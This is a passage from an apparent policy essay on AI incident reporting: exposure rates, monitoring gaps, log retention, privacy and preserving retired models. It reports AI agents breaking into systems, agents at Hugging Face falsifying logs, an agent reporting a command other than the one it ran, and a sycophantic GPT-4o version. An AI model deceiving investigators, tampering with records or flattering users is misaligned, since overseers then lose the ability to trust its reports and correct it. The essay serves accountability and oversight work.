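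Existing templates do not handle this well. Dixon and Frase define their "exposed population size" field as the number of people who suffered harm. In the example, a company would enter 1,000, and a researcher who took the label literally would conclude that the app had harmed everyone who used it. Perset and colleagues come closer with a field for breadth of deployment, but it has only four main levels. "Narrow deployment" can mean one company or a whole city, so two systems at the same level could differ a thousandfold in use.

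The record also has to define what counts as an exposure, such as a user or a conversation. If each of the million users had 20 conversations with the app, there were 20 million conversations. If 1,000 users were each harmed once, the rate is 0.1% per user but 0.005% per conversation. Both figures are correct, so a company could make the app look safer by quoting only the lower one.

It can be hard to decide which exposures are relevant. Anthropic's search for break-ins found four in about 481 million transcripts, or roughly one in 120 million. But a model without internet access can hardly break into another company's systems, and only 9.2 million of the transcripts showed signs of internet access. Among those, the rate was about 52 times higher. Even that rate may be too low, since some of those transcripts may only have mentioned a web address.

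Companies could publish monthly usage figures for each version, much as Waymo publishes its mileage. Researchers could then match these figures to the incidents, so companies would not need to work out exposure for every report. This works only if each record gives the version and the dates, which is another reason to make those fields compulsory for developers.

A large number of exposures can also give false confidence. Suppose a company releases ten updates in a year and one is faulty. Ten million people may have used them, but the company has only ten observations for predicting whether the next update will be faulty. One fault in ten is statistically compatible with a true fault rate anywhere from about 0.3% to 45%.

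The number of victims is uncertain too. If only one in ten harmed people complains, the record will show 100 victims instead of 1,000, and the apparent rate will fall to 0.01%. Marking the figure as "estimated" helps, but a reader also needs to know whether the company checked every user's account or only counted complaint emails.

### What automated monitoring misses

Companies rely on software to notice most failures, because nobody can read millions of conversations a day. Sidhu and colleagues describe several layers of monitoring. Fast filters check users' messages and the model's answers. Slower, more thorough programs examine anything suspicious, and periodic reviews of stored logs look for patterns the other layers missed.

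These layers leave large gaps. In the study by Yan and colleagues (2025), people reported 38.3% of incidents, but those incidents were faults in running cloud services. Software may detect such faults, like a server that has stopped responding, more easily than harm to a person, like a customer who followed bad advice and fell ill a week later. The percentage also leaves out incidents that neither people nor software noticed.

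Making the monitors more sensitive produces more false alarms, and tired staff start to ignore them. Sidhu and colleagues suggest rules for filtering out repeated alerts, but the rules should never hide severe alerts or new kinds of anomaly. They also want companies to measure the average time between the start of an incident and its detection. This is a useful target, but the average leaves out incidents that nobody ever detects, so a company that missed all its slow, hidden failures would appear to detect incidents very quickly.

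Sidhu and colleagues compared the published safety policies of 11 AI developers. Six clearly described a channel for users to report problems. Only Microsoft and Nvidia clearly described a way to monitor or trace their models' output once it is in other companies' products or in circulation; Nvidia, for example, says it embeds watermarks. Companies may do more than they publish, but a victim who does not know which model produced a harmful image has no obvious place to complain.

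### How long the evidence lasts

A log is useful only if it still exists when an investigation starts. According to Ezell and colleagues, as of May 2025 Anthropic kept business customers' inputs and outputs for 30 days by default, and for up to two years if it detected a violation of its rules. Both Anthropic and OpenAI let some approved customers have nothing stored.

Keeping records for 30 days may be enough for a deleted database, whose owner notices at once, but it is far too short for a wrong tax calculation that an audit uncovers the following year. Anthropic's January break-in was not found until August. If it had happened in a customer's account without setting off an alarm, a 30-day limit would have erased the evidence about six months before the discovery.

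Storing everything for years would be expensive, and it would give thieves more private conversations to steal, including those about users' illnesses, debts and marriages. Ezell and colleagues propose a short default storage period that companies extend when somebody reports an incident, and a longer one for riskier work, such as financial decisions or purchases from a user's account. This is a sensible compromise, though it requires companies to predict which work will cause harm that takes a long time to appear.

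Removing names does not fully protect privacy. Sidhu and colleagues cite research in which attackers recovered sensitive information from data that organisations had tried to anonymise. A conversation about a rare disease in a small town may identify the patient even without a name. Removing more details protects people better but can also remove the sentence that caused the failure.

Limiting who can see the logs loses less information. *AI Incident Reporting Framework for India* (Raju and Ravindran, 2025), a discussion paper from an Indian research centre, recommends anonymising incident data, restricting what people may use it for, and granting access by role. A public record could then contain a summary and a reference number, while investigators read the original. OpenAI already has part of such a system. Users who report a problem can include the conversation ID, so staff can find the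 log without the user copying it into the report.

### Logs that an agent can change

The agents that attacked Hugging Face falsified some of the logs that investigators later read, so a complete log may still be wrong. Sidhu and colleagues recommend storing logs in a form that makes unauthorised changes detectable, and recording who has had access to them.

A common way to detect changes to a log is to attach a code to each entry, calculated from that entry and the code before it. If someone alters entry 50, its code no longer matches, and neither do any of the codes after it. Anyone who controlled the whole log could recalculate every code from that point on, so the company also has to keep copies of recent codes where the agent cannot reach them.

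If an agent runs one command and reports another, a log that protects entries from later changes will still keep the false report. The record of what an agent did should therefore come from the tools it used, such as the database that received the command, rather than from the agent's account. When the two disagree, investigators also learn that the agent gave a false account, which may be more important than the original failure.

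### Models that no longer run

Rerunning a failure requires the same model, but companies often replace their models and may withdraw one because it has misbehaved, as OpenAI did with the flattering version of GPT-4o. Withdrawing a model protects users, but nobody can then test why it behaved as it did unless the company keeps a private copy. Ezell and colleagues want companies to give investigators secure access to the version involved in a severe incident, which requires that version to still exist. Storing a model's weights costs little compared with training it, but keeping the old scaffolding and software working takes more effort.

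Investigators may need more than a preserved model, because an agent's behaviour also depends on what its tools return. Ezell and colleagues recommend recording the state of each tool before, during and after the event, down to the contents of a shopping basket. If an agent bought the wrong plane ticket in March, investigators who rerun it in June will find different prices and perhaps a redesigned website. They can instead feed the model the saved responses from March, but only until it does something new, for which they have no saved response.

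The templates could easily address part of this problem by including the dates on which the company plans to delete the log and retire the model. Investigators would then know how long they had, and a regulator could order the company to wait.
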